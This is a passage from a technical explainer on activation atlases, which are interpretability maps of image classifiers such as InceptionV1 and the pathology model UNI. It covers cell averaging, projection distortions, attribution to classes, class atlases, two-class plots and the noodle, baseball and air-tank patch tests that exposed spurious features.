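compared with 10 for metal. The activation vector of an image of bare metal is only 3 degrees away from this average. In the score used for atlases, with n = 4, such an image still gets 99.5 per cent of the highest possible cosine factor. Adding noodles would gain the search almost nothing, so they may well vanish from the picture.

Whitening can change this. If typical activations in the layer are about 1 for the noodle neuron and 10 for the metal neuron, whitening leaves the target's noodle value at 0.5 but reduces its metal value from 10 to 0.1. Noodles would then count for more than metal, and the picture could suggest that the whole cell is about noodles. It is hard to tell from a finished atlas which of the two has happened.

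A cell that contains an even mixture causes a different error. If half of its vectors have 10 for noodles and 0 for fur, and the other half have 0 for noodles and 10 for fur, the average is 5 for each. The picture may show furry noodles, although none of the photographs did.

A finer grid would sometimes help. If the metal cell is divided into four cells of 25 vectors, the average rises to 2 in a cell that contains all five noodle vectors, but it stays close to 0.5 in every cell if the projection has scattered them. Carter and colleagues compare choosing the cell size to choosing the bin width in a histogram. The choice is somewhat arbitrary, and a bad one can hide important features in the averages. In some of their atlases, the grid gets finer as the viewer zooms in.

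De Bodt and colleagues advise against any further computation on two-dimensional maps, since it will pick up the distortions of the projection. An atlas does some of this, because it groups vectors into cells by their position on the plane. Each cell's average uses the original 512 numbers, so the projection can put the wrong vectors together but doesn't alter their values. De Bodt and colleagues also say that anything noticed in such a map is a hypothesis that needs an independent test.

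One partial check is to run the finished pictures back through the network. *Understanding Inhibition Through Maximally Tense Images* (2024) does this in a variant of the atlas for a single feature. For each of roughly 10,000 images, the method estimates how much every neuron in a layer contributes to the feature. It then projects, bins and averages these estimates in the same way as activation vectors. The colour of each picture's border shows how strongly the picture itself activates the feature. This reveals pictures that fail to produce the intended response, but not cells whose average was already misleading.

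### Clustering without a map

A clustering algorithm such as k-means can group the vectors in their original space instead of on a distorted plane. It starts with a chosen number of centres, assigns each vector to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats the last two steps until little changes. The final centres, or centroids, are close to groups of activations that the network produces. Carter and colleagues acknowledge that a grid on a projection does not guarantee this.

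They tried clustering the vectors with k-means, with a version of k-means that compares only their directions, and with DBSCAN, which looks for dense regions. The images made from the centroids were "subjectively worse and less interpretable" than those from the grid. The grid also allows zooming, since smaller cells stay in the same part of the map. They preferred the grid for these reasons but considered the trade-off an open question. They judged the images by appearance, and an image can be easy to read without accurately summarizing its vectors.

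Rathore, Chalapathi and colleagues (2019), in *TopoAct*, made the opposite choice in this trade-off, also with InceptionV1. They object that averaging vectors according to a two-dimensional layout "may introduce errors due to neighborhood distortions". Their method sorts the activation vectors by length into overlapping ranges, runs DBSCAN on the full vectors within each range, and draws a line between any two clusters that share vectors. This produces a graph instead of a map. Each node is a cluster that users can inspect through feature inversions of its average and of individual vectors. Branches in the graph often coincided with meaningful distinctions between classes.

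Looking at individual vectors helps because it shows when an average combines dissimilar ones. But DBSCAN leaves out vectors in sparse regions as outliers, so a rare feature can disappear here too.

*Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows a related kind of graph of a language model's features next to a UMAP map. In one example, two features about music albums were nearest neighbours in the original space, but UMAP distorted the distance between them.

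### What the maps of InceptionV1 showed

The atlas of mixed4c has animal heads at the top left, with eyes, fur and noses but little distinction between species. Fur and the backs of four-legged animals appear further down, followed by legs and feet on various kinds of ground, and then ground without animals. Sand and rock turn gradually into beaches and water. The other side of the map has many kinds of lettering, with people above them. Round foods and fruit form another region, arranged mostly by colour.

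ImageNet has very few classes for people, but people appear in many of its photographs. The network has evidently learned to detect them anyway, presumably because a person is useful evidence for classes like hammers, bow ties and basketballs. Features like this can become misleading. The people in the generated pictures have a uniform skin colour, which Carter and colleagues suspect reflects the training photographs.

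Within some regions, neighbouring pictures change gradually. The size and number of fruits change along one path through the fruit region, and a single person gives way to a crowd along a path through the people. One path through the plants seems to follow how blurred they are. Blur might help the network judge size, since close-ups of insects tend to have blurred backgrounds. But Carter and colleagues drew these paths on the finished map and do not know how they run through the original space.

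Atlases of other layers show how the features change with depth:

| Layer | Position in the network | What the pictures show |
|---|---|---|
| mixed3b | early | textures and simple patterns |
| mixed4c | middle | things many classes share, such as eyes, leaves and water |
| mixed5b | last before the logits | objects and scenes close to the classes themselves |

The layers from mixed4a to mixed4e show some of this happening step by step. Mixed4a has only a vague region for mammals. In mixed4b, animals and people are in separate regions, with some fruit and other food between them, and the regions become more specific in each later layer. Early layers place fabrics with similar textures near each other, and later layers have regions for particular types of clothing.

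New features also arise from combinations of old ones. At mixed4c, sand and water appear in separate pictures, and both count strongly towards the class "sandbar". At mixed5b, one picture contains both. A combined feature is plausible there because a mixed5b vector depends on a larger part of the photograph, and a sandbar is sand with water around it. But averaging separate sand and water vectors could also produce such a picture. Inverting a few of the individual vectors in that cell would show which explanation is right.

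If the fusion is real, mixed4c would be a better layer than mixed5b for checking whether the network uses water as evidence for "sandbar". Water has its own cells at mixed4c, while at mixed5b its effect would be harder to separate from that of the sand.

An atlas does not show how the combinations come about. Even if each of the 512 neurons could only be on or off, there would be more than 10¹⁵⁴ possible activation vectors. Sampling real photographs picks out the interesting ones, but the map presents each as a whole, without the parts it shares with others. Sand and water each have a place at mixed4c, but the map does not show what would happen if they occurred together, or if water occurred with something it never appeared with in the sampled photographs. Carter and colleagues vaguely suspected that matrix factorization might recover some of this structure, but they did not know how.

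### Comparing layers and comparing networks

The projection runs separately for each layer, so similar features in different layers land in unrelated places. Nothing in the data connects the sand cell at mixed4c to the sand-and-water cell at mixed5b, so people matched them by eye.

The same is true of two networks. Carter and colleagues write that it is hard to learn anything by comparing the atlases of two slightly different models. This is a serious limitation for anyone who has retrained a classifier to stop it from using noodles, because no cell in the new atlas corresponds to the old noodle cell.

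Comparing atlases can work when the differences are large and the images are simple. In *Wider Networks Learn Better Features*, Gilboa and Gur-Ari (2019) trained networks to recognize handwritten digits, with either 20 or 2,048 neurons in the layer before the output. Both were 99.0 per cent accurate. The wide network's atlas had separate groups for 4s with a closed top, 2s with a loop and 7s with a crossbar, while the narrow network's atlas had none of these groups. When they used digits shifted sideways by varying amounts, each digit formed a ring in the wide network's atlas, and the position on the ring corresponded to the size of the shift.

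These atlases suggested that wide layers retain information that the task doesn't require. Gilboa and Gur-Ari then tested this without an atlas. They trained networks of different widths to recognize only how far a digit had moved, then retrained just the last layer to recognize the digit. All the networks were about equally good at the first task, but the wide ones were much better at the second. This is good evidence for the hypothesis, and a convincing example of using atlases to find ideas for experiments.

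### An atlas for pathologists

In March 2026, Gustav and colleagues published the most thorough attempt so far to test whether experts can read the pictures in an atlas. They used UNI, a vision transformer trained on microscope images of tissue. They kept its weights fixed and trained only a final layer to compute the logits.

Gustav and colleagues used two datasets. One has 100,000 small images, or patches, from 86 slides of colorectal tissue, with nine labels such as fat, mucus, smooth muscle and tumour. The other has patches from eleven types of cancer. They made one atlas for the tissue types and three for the cancers, covering five, eight and all eleven types.

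They changed the 2019 procedure in several ways. In addition to a token for each square of the image, UNI has a class token that gathers information from all the squares. Its activation vector describes the whole patch, so they didn't need to choose a random position. They projected these vectors with t-SNE and used a 10-by-10 grid for the tissue types and a 20-by-20 grid for the cancers. For the inversion, they replaced the 2019 score with squared distance, as described earlier.

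The researchers compared all 24 layers on the tissue data and took the vectors from layer 14. Early layers separated the tissue types poorly. Late layers gave more detailed pictures, but the map broke up into specialized fragments. Layer 14 was a compromise. Since the researchers chose it partly for how well it separated the tissues, other layers would probably have given less favourable results.

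Four pathologists, one of them board-certified, then labelled the picture in each cell independently. They could choose one of the classes or mark the picture as uncertain. Gustav and colleagues measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the fraction of pairs of raters who give a picture the same label, averaged over all pictures. Chance agreement is the fraction expected if raters assigned labels at random, each as often as it occurs in the data. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. With nine equally common labels, for example, chance agreement would be 1/9, and a kappa of 0.58 would mean that two pathologists gave the same label to about 63 per cent of pictures.

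The study also calculated agreement after merging the adenocarcinomas (cancers of gland-forming tissue), which look alike even when they come from different organs:

| Atlas | Kappa, all classes separate | Kappa, adenocarcinomas merged |
|---|---|---|
| Nine tissue types | 0.58 | – |
| Five cancers | 0.59 | 0.82 |
| Eight cancers | – | 0.30 |
| Eleven cancers | 0.11 | 0.37 |

The larger set of cancers seems to have lowered kappa more than the finer labels did. Gustav and colleagues emphasize the contrast between a kappa of 0.82 for coarse cancer groups and 0.11 for the finest subclasses, but the first figure comes from an atlas of five cancers and the second from an atlas of eleven. Merging the adenocarcinomas raises kappa by 0.23 in the five-cancer atlas and by 0.26 in the eleven-cancer atlas. Going from five cancers to eleven lowers it by at least 0.45, with or without merging.

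Agreement on real tissue patches was 0.75, so the atlas pictures lost some of what makes the tissues recognizable. Agreement on the atlas pictures was still higher than the 0.31 for images optimized to maximize a class's logit.

Gustav and colleagues conclude that agreement on the eleven cancers was low because the atlas reflects how similar the cancers are, and point out that the pathologists also agreed less about real images of them. This is probably part of the explanation, but similar cancers are also more likely to share a cell, and the average of several cancers may look like none of them. The network could still distinguish the cancers, since the classifier labelled 86 per cent of patches correctly with eleven cancers, slightly more than the 82 per cent with five. The information that separates them is therefore in UNI's final layer, and either layer 14 doesn't contain it yet or the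 pictures don't show it.

Four pathologists can also agree on a wrong label. Gustav and colleagues treat kappa as a measure of how consistently experts interpret the pictures, not as a validation of the model. They also looked for an automatic substitute for the experts. On the tissue atlas, labels based on attribution agreed with the pathologists about as well as the pathologists agreed with each other. Measures of visual similarity gave mixed results, and none of the methods could fully replace the experts.

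The study did not look for misleading correlations. The pathologists could only choose a class or say they were uncertain, so they could not report that a picture showed, for instance, the staining colour of a particular laboratory. Such a colour could mislead the classifier if most slides of one cancer came from the same laboratory. The cancer dataset's colours, unlike the tissue dataset's, were not standardized, although random changes of brightness, contrast and saturation during training would have made colour less useful to the classifier. Finding this kind of fault in an atlas would require knowing which of its cells raise the logit of which cancer.

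## Linking the atlas to classes and comparing two classes

*Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* pairs every activation vector with 1,000 **attributions**, one for each class. Each attribution is a number that estimates how much the activation vector raises or lowers that class's logit, which the picture in an atlas cell doesn't show. With attributions, an inspector can search the map by class and compare the evidence for "wok" with the evidence for "frying pan".

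### How a cell gets its label

The attribution of an activation vector h to a class c is a dot product:

attribution to c = h · (gradient of c's logit with respect to h)

The gradient lists how fast the logit would rise if each neuron's value at that position went up slightly. The formula multiplies each neuron's activation by its rate and adds up the results to give how fast the logit changes as the vector h gets longer. If the attribution is 3, making h one per cent longer raises the logit by about 0.03.

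Suppose a layer has one neuron for cooked food and one for thin strands, and a position in the middle of some noodles gives h = (2, 1). With these invented gradients, the attributions are:

| Class | Gradient | Attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Carbonara | (1, 4) | 2 × 1 + 1 × 4 = 6 |
| Wok | (0.5, 2) | 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 2 = 3 |
| Frying pan | (1, 0.5) | 2 × 1 + 1 × 0.5 = 2.5 |

If all the vectors in a cell are like this one, the cell gets the label "carbonara". Usually the vectors differ, and so do their gradients, which can depend on the rest of the photograph. Carter and colleagues therefore compute each vector's attributions in its own photograph, average them over the cell, and label the cell with the class that has the highest average. Gustav and colleagues did the same in their atlases for pathologists.

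The label on an atlas picture can name an object that the picture doesn't show. In the atlas of mixed4c, pictures of plain water have strong attributions to "starfish", "stingray" and "hippopotamus" as well as "lakeside", and pictures of bare ground have attributions to "doormat" and "ant". These mismatches help an inspector because they suggest that the network uses an object's surroundings as evidence for the object.

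The attribution rule comes from *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* and resembles Grad-CAM, a popular method for highlighting the parts of a photograph that matter for a class. Unlike the atlas rule, Grad-CAM first averages each neuron's gradient over all positions. Suppose a strand neuron has an activation of 2 at two positions, and its gradient for "wok" is 1 at the first and −1 at the second. The average gradient is 0, so Grad-CAM gives both positions an attribution of 0, while the atlas rule gives them 2 and −2. *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (Draelos and Carin, 2020) shows that the averaging can make Grad-CAM highlight places the network did not use. The paper's alternative, HiResCAM, uses the same gradient-times-activation rule as the atlas.

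### Exact at mixed5b, approximate before it

After mixed5b, the network only averages each neuron over the 49 positions and computes a weighted sum. If w is the list of weights for a class and h₁ to h₄₉ are the activation vectors, then

logit = b + (w·h₁ + w·h₂ + … + w·h₄₉) / 49

The gradient with respect to each vector is w/49, so the vector's attribution is w·h/49, which is its term in the sum. The 49 attributions add up to the logit minus b, which is the same for every photograph. Draelos and Carin derive this for all networks that end in the same way, and name GoogLeNet as an example. If the noodle vector above came from mixed5b, replacing it with zeros would lower the "wok" logit by exactly 3.

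Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, prove that when only a linear step remains between a layer and the logit, multiplying activations by gradients gives the best possible score on three tests of attribution methods. The tests remove features from the layer, or add them, and track the output. They also tried eight attribution methods at four depths of another network, ResNet50, and found that the estimates became more faithful in later layers.

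Activations from mixed4d pass through three more blocks. These blocks set negative sums to zero and contain max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood. Carter and colleagues treat everything after the chosen layer as linear, with the slope it has at the current activations. This approximation is inaccurate if the slope changes between the current activation and zero. In the table, x is the value of the strand neuron, and both responses are invented.

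| How the "wok" logit responds to x | x in the photograph | Attribution | Actual fall if x drops to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises by 2 per unit until x = 1, then stays level | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Stays level until x = 3, then rises by 2 per unit | 4 | 8 | 2 |

The first row shows saturation. There are already enough strands that a few more or fewer make no difference, so the attribution is 0 even though the strands matter. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), every method that uses only the slope at one point has this weakness. Averaging the slope from zero to the actual value fixes it. In the first row, the average slope is 2/3, and multiplying it by 3 gives the correct answer, 2. Averaging requires many gradients per vector instead of one, which would take a lot of computation for a million vectors.

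Max pooling causes another problem. If two neighbouring activations are 5.0 and 4.9, only the 5.0 passes through, so the 4.9 gets a gradient of zero. This fills the gradients with noise and checkerboard patterns. Carter and colleagues therefore follow *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* and divide the gradient among the neighbours in proportion to their activations. The attributions become less noisy, but they no longer use the network's true gradient.

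Carter and colleagues did not measure how much the attributions in earlier layers differ from the true effects. The best recent measurements come from language models. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) compared attributions with the measured effects of changing a feature. When the change was about as large as the feature's highest observed activation, the attribution had the right sign for nearly all pairs of feature and task. When the change was five times that size, the measured effect differed from the attribution by more than half the attribution's size for most pairs. Removing a vector from a photograph is comparable to the smaller change, so these results are mildly encouraging for atlases, although language models and image classifiers are very different networks.

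Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, found that most of the error comes from the layers after the component in question, and that the curvature of the component's own response is almost useless for predicting it. They propose a reliability score based on how quickly the slope changes, divided by the size of the estimate. When the score is near 1, the error can be as large as the estimate or reverse its sign. An atlas of a vision transformer could use this score to flag doubtful labels. The score would not work on InceptionV1, because the network's response after mixed4d is piecewise linear. The slope is constant within each piece, so the score would be zero even when removing the vector crosses several boundaries between pieces.

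At mixed5b, the gradient for a class is the same in every photograph. In earlier layers it depends on what else is in the picture, and averaging over a cell hides this variation. An average attribution of 3 to "wok" could come from a cell in which every vector scores 3, or from one in which half score 9 and half score −3. In the second cell, the same feature is evidence for a wok in some photographs and against it in others. In the earliest layers, the averages are very small and the labels fairly arbitrary. According to Carter and colleagues, this is because a texture has little to do with any particular class until its surroundings are known.

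### Fireboats and streetcars

To show the evidence for a single class, Carter and colleagues fade each picture in the atlas according to its attribution to that class. Pictures with a large attribution stay visible, and those with little or negative attribution become transparent. They demonstrate this with "fireboat", the class for boats that fight fires.

At mixed4d, three groups of pictures stay visible, showing windows, cranes and water. None of them shows a fireboat, but later layers can combine these features, which together describe one fairly well. The mixed4d atlas is therefore more useful for finding misleading features than an atlas of mixed5b, where the features are closer to whole classes. Water is an unsurprising feature for this class, but it is spurious by the definition used here because it is not part of a fireboat.

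The windows have a strong attribution to "fireboat" and an even stronger one to "streetcar". This is presumably because rows of windows cover much of a streetcar's side, while a fireboat has only a few in its cabin. The network can still tell the two apart, because the logits depend on the whole photograph. Water favours "fireboat" and buildings favour "streetcar", so a row of windows with water around it can end up as a fireboat. (Carter and colleagues say that they cherry-picked these examples to keep the article short, and they leave out negative attributions, so there may be other differences that matter as much.)

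A cell's label names only the class with the highest attribution. Someone searching for cells labelled "fireboat" could easily overlook the window cells, which are labelled "streetcar" but are one of the three main kinds of evidence for "fireboat".

The example also raises a question about how to divide the credit. Suppose a later neuron responds only to cranes and water together:

activation = max(0, crane + water − 1)

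If both values are 1, the activation is 1. The gradient is 1 for each, so crane and water both get an attribution of 1, which adds up to twice the activation they produce. Each attribution is correct in the sense that removing only that feature would reduce the activation from 1 to 0. But if we start with neither feature and add the water first, the water has no effect and the crane gets all the credit. If we add the crane first, the water gets all the credit. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* calls such attributions "path-dependent" and considers whether the problem might undermine attribution altogether. It concludes that attribution between adjacent layers is well-founded, and that path-dependence is probably not the dominant concern for high-level features further from the output either. The second conclusion rests on the researchers' experience that attributions to high-level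 features are more consistent than attributions to pixels, and they give no measurements.

### Atlases for a single class

A **class activation atlas** projects, averages and inverts only the vectors that matter for one class, leaving out the rest instead of fading them. Carter and colleagues got better results here with t-SNE than with UMAP, and suspect this is because the data are much sparser.

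The atlas for "snorkel" shows the ocean, underwater scenes and colourful masks. Google's announcement of *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* has four more examples. The atlas for "red fox" shows pointed ears and white snouts surrounded by red fur, but also woods and snow. The one for "ibex" shows horns and brown fur, along with rocky hillsides. Snow and hillsides are part of the animals' habitats, and a classifier that depended on them might fail on a fox in a city street. The purple flowers in the atlas for "artichoke" are probably the plant's own blossoms, although they can look as out of place as the snow. The atlas for "tile roof" mostly shows the same tiles at different sizes and angles. An atlas doesn't show which features are core and which are spurious, so someone who knows the subject has to judge.

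There are two ways to select the vectors:

- The **rank filter** keeps a vector if its strongest attribution is to the class.
- The **magnitude filter** keeps a vector if its attribution to the class is large, even if its attribution to another class is larger.

The table applies to both the noodle vector and an invented vector from a blurry kitchen background. The magnitude filter keeps attributions of at least 2.

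| Vector | Carbonara | Wok | Frying pan | Rank filter for "wok" | Magnitude filter for "wok" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noodles | 6 | 3 | 2.5 | drops it | keeps it |
| Background | 0 | 0.3 | 0.1 | keeps it | drops it |

The rank filter drops the noodles because their attribution to "carbonara" is higher than to "wok", although they contribute ten times as much to "wok" as the background does. In a real example from Carter and colleagues, fish often appear with snorkelers and are evidence for "snorkel", but they may be stronger evidence for a class of fish.

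This makes the rank filter risky for finding misleading correlations. If the misleading object has its own ImageNet class, that class will often have the strongest attribution, and the filter will remove the vectors an inspector needs to see. The filter is more likely to keep vectors for objects without their own class, such as people, whose strongest attribution may well be to "hammer" or "bow tie".

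The magnitude filter has a different weakness: it drops weak features, such as the blurry background, even though a weak feature that occurs at many positions can contribute more to the logit in total than a strong one at a single position. The result also depends on the chosen cut-off. With a cut-off of 4 instead of 2, the noodles would disappear from the atlas for "wok". One can combine the filters, for example by keeping a vector only if the class is among its ten highest attributions and the attribution is fairly large.

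### Plotting two classes against each other

Two class atlases are hard to compare side by side because they share much of their content. For example, metal, handles and food are evidence for both woks and frying pans. Carter and colleagues therefore combine the classes in one plot. They select vectors with the magnitude filter and set each one's horizontal position to the difference between its attributions to the two classes. The vertical position comes from t-SNE, which puts similar vectors at similar heights. They show feature visualizations of the vectors, as in other atlases.

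The noodle vector has a difference of 3 − 2.5 = 0.5, so it appears slightly to the "wok" side of the centre. Its attribution to "carbonara" does not affect this difference, although it is twice as high as its attribution to "wok". The plot's main advantage for finding misleading features is that it shows when a vector helps to decide between the two classes being compared, even if the vector is mostly about a third. If the vector came from mixed5b, the difference of 0.5 would mean that, compared with a vector of zeros, it multiplies the odds of "wok" against "frying pan" by exactly e to the power of 0.5, or about 1.65.

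The plot's horizontal axis is more trustworthy than its vertical axis. The vertical axis has all the weaknesses of t-SNE, and reducing 512 or 1,024 numbers to one dimension loses even more information than reducing them to two. The horizontal axis measures how strongly a vector favours one class over the other, so distances along it are meaningful to the extent that the attributions are accurate. It can also separate contexts that an ordinary atlas would average together. For example, if noodles favour "wok" in some photographs and "frying pan" in others, their vectors land on different sides of the plot.

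The difference between two attributions doesn't show their size, so values of 3 and 2.5 give the same position as 10 and 9.5. The filter can also remove features that distinguish the classes well. A cut-off of 2 would remove a vector with attributions of 1.5 to "wok" and −1 to "frying pan", even though its difference of 2.5 is five times that of the noodles.

OpenAI's *Introducing activation atlases* describes the real plot for these two classes. Most of the plot shows expected differences, with squarer frying pans and rounder, deeper woks. But it also shows food, with noodles on the "wok" side. Similar plots for other pairs of classes pointed to features such as a baseball and a metal cylinder.

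### If the noodles were not there

A position on the "wok" side doesn't by itself show that removing the noodles would make "frying pan" more likely. In the worked example, the vector (2, 1) favours "wok" by 0.5, but this is the net effect of two neurons. The food neuron favours "frying pan" by 2 × (1 − 0.5) = 1, and the strand neuron favours "wok" by 1 × (2 − 0.5) = 1.5. The picture in the cell shows both at once, so a viewer can't tell which part of it accounts for the 0.5.

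The size of the effect also depends on what replaces the noodles. Attribution implicitly compares the vector with a vector of zeros, which a photograph of a pan is unlikely to produce. If rice replaced the noodles, the new vector might be (2, 0), with as much food but no strands. Its attributions would be 1 to "wok" and 2 to "frying pan". The difference would then shift from 0.5 in favour of "wok" to 1 in favour of "frying pan", a change of 1.5. That is three times what the plot suggests, even if the gradients are exactly right. If the rest of the photograph favours "wok" by 5, the label would still stay the same.

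A further complication is that the influence of an object doesn't stay where the object is. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, tested this on images from which they could remove a single feature, such as the background behind a bird. They ran each image through a classifier with and without the feature. Then, at one layer at a time, they replaced the activation vectors at the feature's position with those from the image without it, and measured how much of the feature's effect on the logit disappeared:

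share removed = (original logit − logit after replacement) / (original logit − logit without the feature)

If noodles raise the "wok" logit from 7 to 10, and replacing their vectors at some layer lowers it to 7.3, the replacement removes a 0.9 share of the increase. If replacing them at a later layer lowers it only to 9.7, the share is 0.1. Wang and Lu found that replacing the vectors at the original position still works when the difference between the two versions of an image first spreads to other positions, but loses most of its effect at later layers.

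This complicates the choice of layer. At mixed5b, attribution is exact for each activation vector, but a vector at the rim of the pan may already contain information about the noodles next to it. A cell that shows a rim could therefore have a high attribution to "wok" partly because of the noodles. At mixed4c or mixed4d, the noodles are easier to separate from their surroundings, but attribution is only approximate.

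Gustav and colleagues advise against reading their atlases as causal explanations. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends treating features with a large attribution as a shortlist and checking each one by replacing it or switching it off. For a feature that people can recognize, such as noodles, changing the photograph and running the classifier again is simpler.

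## The noodle, baseball and air-tank cases and how they were tested

When a picture in one of their two-class plots looked out of place, Carter and colleagues found a photograph of the thing it seemed to show, pasted a small copy into a photograph of the other class, and ran InceptionV1 again. This **patch test** uses no attributions or generated pictures, so if errors in those lead to a wrong guess, they can't also make it pass the test.

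### Three odd pictures

One plot compared "snorkel" with "scuba diver", and much of it made sense. The "snorkel" side had clear tubes and creatures that looked like birds, and the "scuba diver" side had turtles and creatures that looked like sharks. In gotcha!'s *A new tool from Google and OpenAI lets us better see*, a repost of a 2019 article from The Verge, Carter says the animals differ because birds stay near the surface, where people snorkel, while turtles live deeper.

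But the "scuba diver" side also had something round, shiny and metallic, with a strong attribution to "steam locomotive". This puzzled the researchers. They pasted a picture of a steam locomotive into a photograph labelled "snorkel", and the classifier's answer changed to "scuba diver". Their explanation is that the smooth, curved metal of a locomotive looks like a diver's air tank, so the detectors that the network uses for locomotives also respond to tanks. (VentureBeat reports that the locomotive went into a photograph of a scuba diver, but *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* has it in a snorkel photograph, and only that version tests the idea.)

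According to The Verge, the researchers thought of the air tanks only after the test. The test confirmed that a locomotive counts as evidence for "scuba diver", but it did not involve air tanks. To check that part of the explanation, one could cover the tanks in photographs of divers and see whether the locomotive-like activations disappear and the "scuba diver" logit falls.

Another plot compared "grey whale" with "great white shark", two animals that may show only a fin above the water. According to Google's announcement of *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, the shark's class atlas shows the expected water and triangular fins, along with something that looks like a baseball. Carter and colleagues concluded that one detector responds both to the red stitching on a baseball and to a shark's white teeth and pink inner mouth. The baseball-like image appears even at mixed5b,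 where attributions are exact, and its highest attribution there is to "baseball". When they pasted a small baseball into a photograph of a grey whale, the top label became "great white shark".

This test also rules out the possibility that the picture is just the average of a cell that mixed shark vectors with baseball vectors. Such mixing would not explain why a baseball shifts the classification from "grey whale" towards "great white shark".

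In the plot for "frying pan" and "wok", the unexpected picture was of noodles, which had a strong attribution to "carbonara". Carter and colleagues pasted noodles into a photograph of a frying pan. This lowered the score for the original class less than the patches in the other two cases did. They had reason to expect a smaller effect because the noodles were nearer the centre of their plot. The result is weak evidence that position on the plot's horizontal axis predicts the size of the effect, but three cases are too few to show that it generally does.

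In all three cases, the picture that revealed the misleading correlation had a strong attribution to a third class ("steam locomotive", "baseball" or "carbonara"). A rank filter would probably have removed all three pictures.

### The size of the patch

As the baseball in the whale photograph gets bigger, the top label changes a second time, from "great white shark" to "baseball". A simple calculation can reproduce this. Suppose that each position in the original photograph contributes 10 to "grey whale", 9 to "great white shark" and nothing to "baseball", while each position covered by the patch contributes 0, 12 and 30. The logits are averages over all positions, as they are after mixed5b (the numbers are invented):

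| Share of the image under the patch | Grey whale | Great white shark | Baseball | Top label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 9 | 0 | Grey whale |
| 10% | 9 | 9.3 | 3 | Great white shark |
| 30% | 7 | 9.9 | 9 | Great white shark |
| 50% | 5 | 10.5 | 15 | Baseball |

The baseball always raises the score for "baseball" more than the score for "great white shark". But "great white shark" starts only 1 point behind the whale, so a small increase is enough to put it ahead, while "baseball" starts 10 points behind. In a photograph of a teapot, both might start from zero, and "baseball" would then stay ahead of "great white shark" at every size. The trick therefore depends on choosing two classes to which the network already gives similar scores.

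The second change of label is hardly an error, since a photograph half filled by a baseball is arguably a photograph of a baseball. *Adversarial Patch* (Brown, Mané and colleagues, 2017) argues that a network trained on photographs with one label each must learn to pick out the most salient object. Only the small baseball reveals a fault, because it makes the network label the picture as something that isn't in it.

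### A fault in the data and a fault in the detector

Carter and colleagues suspect that ImageNet has more photographs of woks with noodles than of frying pans with noodles. If so, the network's noodle detector works correctly, but the network wrongly uses noodles to tell woks from frying pans.

In the shark case, by contrast, teeth and the inside of the mouth are core features of a great white shark, so they are a sound basis for classification. The problem is that the network's detector for them also responds to the stitching on a baseball. Carter and colleagues call such detectors **multi-use features** because they react to very different things that look alike. The locomotive detector is another, if the explanation about air tanks is right. Neither case requires ImageNet to contain many photos of sharks with baseballs or divers with locomotives.

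Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks*, make a similar distinction. They found that pasting a cat into a photograph of an envelope makes a classifier label the image a carton, which they attribute to bias in the dataset. They also found that black and white birds can be misclassified as killer whales, which they attribute to the way the network represents images.

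According to OpenAI's announcement, noodles in the corner of the image fool the model 45 per cent of the time, while some patches that exploit overloaded detectors succeed up to 93 per cent of the time. The noodle fault may well cause more wrong labels in use, however, because frying pans with noodles in them are more common than baseballs next to whales. OpenAI also considers the noodles the more interesting example because they are "correlated, but not causal", which resembles problems of fairness and bias. A classifier that uses noodles to recognize a wok could similarly use a personal characteristic that is only correlated with the label.

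### How a network comes to share a detector

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), which shares several authors with the atlas article published a year earlier, studies InceptionV1's neurons more closely. It calls a neuron **polysemantic** if it responds to several unrelated things. Its example is a neuron in mixed4e that responds to both cats and cars. Feature visualization of this neuron shows separate pictures of whiskers, furry legs and shiny bodywork rather than a subtle pattern they share.

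Olah and colleagues followed the detection of cars from layer to layer and found evidence that the network separates cars from animals before mixing them. A neuron in mixed4c detects cars and apparently little else. It responds to windows at the top of its patch and wheels at the bottom. The next layer has no such neuron, and the network instead spreads the information about cars over several neurons that mostly detect dogs.

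Olah and colleagues call this **superposition** and suggest that it saves neurons. If dogs and cars rarely appear together, a later layer can still distinguish them by the pattern across several neurons, so the network doesn't need a dedicated neuron for cars. This is possible because a layer with 512 neurons has only 512 directions at right angles to each other, but vastly more that are almost at right angles.

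"Almost" has a price, which is that a strong response along one direction also registers slightly along the others. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) describes how networks partly make up for this interference with negative biases that cut off small responses. Suppose a neuron that looks for a shark's mouth gets 0.3 from a baseball of strength 1, and its bias is −0.4. Its activation is

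max(0, 0.3 − 0.4) = 0

and the baseball has no effect. A baseball of strength 3 contributes 0.9 and gives an activation of 0.5. Two weaker objects that each contribute 0.3 would get past the bias as well, with an activation of 0.2. Someone who knows which directions overlap can exploit this. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, built artificial settings in which they controlled the amount of superposition, and found that superposition alone was enough to make a network vulnerable to adversarial examples.

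Polysemanticity doesn't quite fit the detector shared by the baseball and the shark, because a polysemantic neuron responds to things with nothing in common, and stitching and teeth look somewhat alike. The shark detector could be an ordinary detector for a single pattern, such as rows of small marks where red meets white, that the network uses for both baseballs and sharks. There seems to be no published analysis of the detector's weights that would settle this.

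Olah and colleagues tested InceptionV1's curve detectors on artificial images of curves. They found that each detector responds only to curves near its own orientation, and not strongly to straight lines or sharp corners. A similar test might help here, using drawings that change gradually from stitching to teeth. A detector for a shared pattern should respond to all the drawings. If the response disappears in the middle and comes back, the detector probably responds to stitching and teeth as two separate patterns.

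This difference makes the noodle case easier to fix, at least in principle, because one can change the training photographs. If noodles were as common in the frying-pan photographs as in the wok photographs, they would do little to distinguish the two, and the model would probably learn to give them little weight.

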